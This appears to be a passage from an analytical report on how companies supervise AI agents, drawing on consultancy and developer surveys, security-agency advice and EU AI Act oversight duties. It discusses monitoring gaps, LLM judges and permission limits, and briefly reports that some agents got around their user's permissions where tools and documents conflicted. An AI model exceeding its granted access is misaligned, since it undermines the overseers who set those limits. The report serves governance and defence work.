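McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of seniority in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The 40% is a share of 595 respondents, some of whom may work for the same company, though people sometimes quote it as a share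 of large firms.

The increase shows that agent use is spreading, but not that agents are acting with less supervision. McKinsey's definition requires an agent to plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. An agent that researches a complaint and drafts a reply could meet this definition even if an employee reads and sends every reply.

Tinkoff and colleagues single out 92 "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. They were more likely than other respondents to say that their organisation was working to reduce the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. This is weak evidence for enforcement, because "working to reduce" could mean a gate, a better log or a training course. High performers also scale more agents, so they have more unintended actions to worry about, and a well-managed company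 may do well at both profit and risk control without one causing the other.

In Deloitte's 15 interviews, one AI leader reported discovering that their company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running. This matters more for enforcement than the maturity figure, because a company cannot route an agent's actions through a gate if it does not know the agent exists. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common the problem is.

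Both consultancies sell advice on AI, so they have a reason to present weak governance as an urgent problem. The web page for the Deloitte survey invites readers to start their "Agentic Journey with Deloitte", and two of the McKinsey authors lead the firm's AI business. Executives, however, have a reason to understate the problem, since few like to describe their own controls as immature. It is therefore hard to tell whether 21% is too high or too low.

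### What developers report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents, using an online questionnaire between late July and late October 2025. The main results cover the 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams. They recruited people partly through events and their own professional networks. Every question was optional, so some results are based on about 30 answers.

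The most relevant question was how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from a user. Of the 60 developers who answered, 47% chose "four or fewer" and another 21% chose "ten or fewer", so 68% reported a limit of ten steps or fewer. These 60 systems are not a random sample, and even if they were, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. Pan and colleagues warn against reading their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

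The paper calls this the number of steps before "human intervention", but the question was only about steps before user input. A customer-service agent might look up an order, issue a refund and then ask whether the customer needs anything else. That is only a few steps before user input, but nobody has approved the refund. The questionnaire also allowed the "user" to be another program, though this probably made little difference because 92.5% of the systems mainly served people.

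The interviews are better evidence of how closely companies control their agents. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It does each step on its own but cannot change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in an isolated test environment.

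Teams also limited what agents could do:

- Six teams allowed their agents only to read data. One such agent diagnoses faults in online services and proposes repairs, which engineers then carry out.
- Three teams kept agents in isolated or simulated environments. One agent rewrites and tests code in a copy of the system, and the changes go live only after software has verified them.
- One team built a restricted set of functions between the agent and the production tools.
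- One team gave the agent the same permissions as its user, but reported that agents could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

These teams prevent many harmful actions, mostly through fixed workflows, narrow permissions and people who carry out the agent's proposals, rather than through a gate that tracks the history of a run. The checks on rewritten code come closest to runtime enforcement, because the new code does not affect the live system until it passes.

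### Where older monitoring may be enough

Short runs fit the assumptions of DevOps and MLOps much better than long ones. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a run of four steps is right about 96% of the time, a run of ten about 90%, and a run of twenty about 82%. When developers also fix the order of the tasks, they can write an alert for any departure from it, and tests before release cover more of what the agent will do in production.

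If an agent only reads data and writes reports for an engineer, its worst ordinary failure is a misleading report. Traces, tests and regular reviews of sampled reports are probably enough, and a gate would have few actions to check. If an engineer has to carry out every repair, the engineer already serves as the gate. The general claim that companies need runtime enforcement for agents therefore doesn't hold for many of the agents in this survey.

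A short run can still do serious harm. An agent can leak customer data in two steps, by retrieving it and then sending it outside the company. Of the 29 or so developers who answered a question about data, 69% said their system retrieved confidential or sensitive information. The survey does not show how many of those systems could also send it out. Whether a system can do both is a better guide to whether a company needs a gate than the number of steps in a run.

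Human review also leaves gaps. Of 31 developers, 74% relied on people to check the quality of the output, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used rules. In the interviews, teams with a judge sent its low-confidence cases to experts and reviewed a random sample of the rest. An error that the judge confidently accepts will therefore reach the user unless it falls in the sample. Feedback can be slow too. The team with the insurance agent learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

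Developers did not seem to consider governance their main problem. Of the 29 who ranked their challenges, 11 put technical performance (which includes reliability) first, 5 chose compliance and user trust, and 1 chose transparency and governance. They may underestimate the risk, or they may have already restricted their agents so much that little risk remains. Pan and colleagues favour the second explanation for security.

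Adding a gate would rarely make an agent too slow. Of 53 developers, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer, so a three-second check would hardly matter for their systems. It would matter for the voice agents in the study, which have to keep up with a conversation.

These results are all about a year old. Prototypes and research systems in the same survey ran for more steps than deployed ones, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign that teams deliberately reduce autonomy when they deploy an agent. If companies loosen these limits as models improve, the case for gates will strengthen. Neither Deloitte nor McKinsey asked about the length of runs, so their surveys cannot show whether companies are loosening them.

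### Advice from security agencies and governments

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice treats an agent's privileges, such as permission to use a tool or change a system, as part of the agentic system itself. This is useful for assessing risk because the same model can be harmless with one set of permissions and dangerous with another.

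CISA (2026) summarises the advice as limiting agents' access, overseeing them closely and monitoring them continuously. Privacy Guides Community (2026), an online forum, quotes a stricter passage that recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

In Pan and colleagues' small sample, 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data. If that share is typical, most deployed agents do not fit the agencies' advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks. The survey ended six months before the agencies published this advice, so it cannot show whether companies ignored it, but some companies would have to change a lot to follow it.

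Limiting agents to low-risk tasks is an alternative to enforcement. A company that keeps agents away from payments and customer records has little need for a gate on payments or outgoing email, but it gives up much of what makes agents valuable. The two approaches can work together, because the risk of a task depends partly on its controls. An agent that can issue refunds of any size is not low-risk, but if code outside the agent limits each refund to $20 and the daily total to $500, the company can lose at most $500 a day through refunds and might reasonably consider that low enough.

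Other governments' guidance is also voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023, before enterprise agents were common. It organises the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves the choice of controls to the company. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) deals with agents directly and advises companies to limit an agent's tools and data in advance. It also advises them to define points at which a person must approve an action, such as before an irreversible step. This is close to the case for a gate, but reviewers can handle only so many requests, so the company still has to decide which actions are important enough to need approval.

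Agreement among agencies is some evidence that security specialists consider these controls sensible, but the agencies can all share the same untested assumption.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding law, but most of its relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that prepares quarterly reports or handles ordinary refunds would usually fall outside this category.

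The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name, and deployers, who use it. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

| Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it | When it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce known risks through design and controls (Article 9) | Provider | Before release and throughout the system's life |
| Make the system record events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | While the system runs |
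| Make effective human oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider | Before, during or after an action, depending on the design |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it presents a risk (Article 26) | Deployer | During and after use |
| Collect and analyse data on performance after release (Article 72) | Provider | After actions |

The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system, and companies must generally keep them for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain. OpenTelemetry's default settings omit an email's recipient and text, so a log made with them might not be enough to identify a risk, and the company would probably have to turn on some optional fields.

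Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, for example with a button. A stop button works well for a system that ranks job applicants, because a recruiter can read the ranking before anyone acts on it. It is much less useful for an agent that sends rejection letters itself, since the letters may have gone out before anyone presses the button.

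The Act does not generally require a company to check each action before it takes effect. The only exception among high-risk uses is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule works like a gate because it names an action and a condition that must be met first.

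The general duties might still lead a company to install a gate. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy. A regulator could reasonably conclude that logs and a stop button are not enough for an agent that rejects applicants or denies loans without review. But the provider could instead satisfy the regulator by having a person make each final decision or by using a more predictable program.

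Companies have until 2 December 2027 to meet these duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Many older guides give the original deadlines of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, which an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Regulators cannot penalise a company for failing to meet the high-risk duties until the new deadlines, so there are no enforcement cases to show how they will apply the oversight rules to agents.
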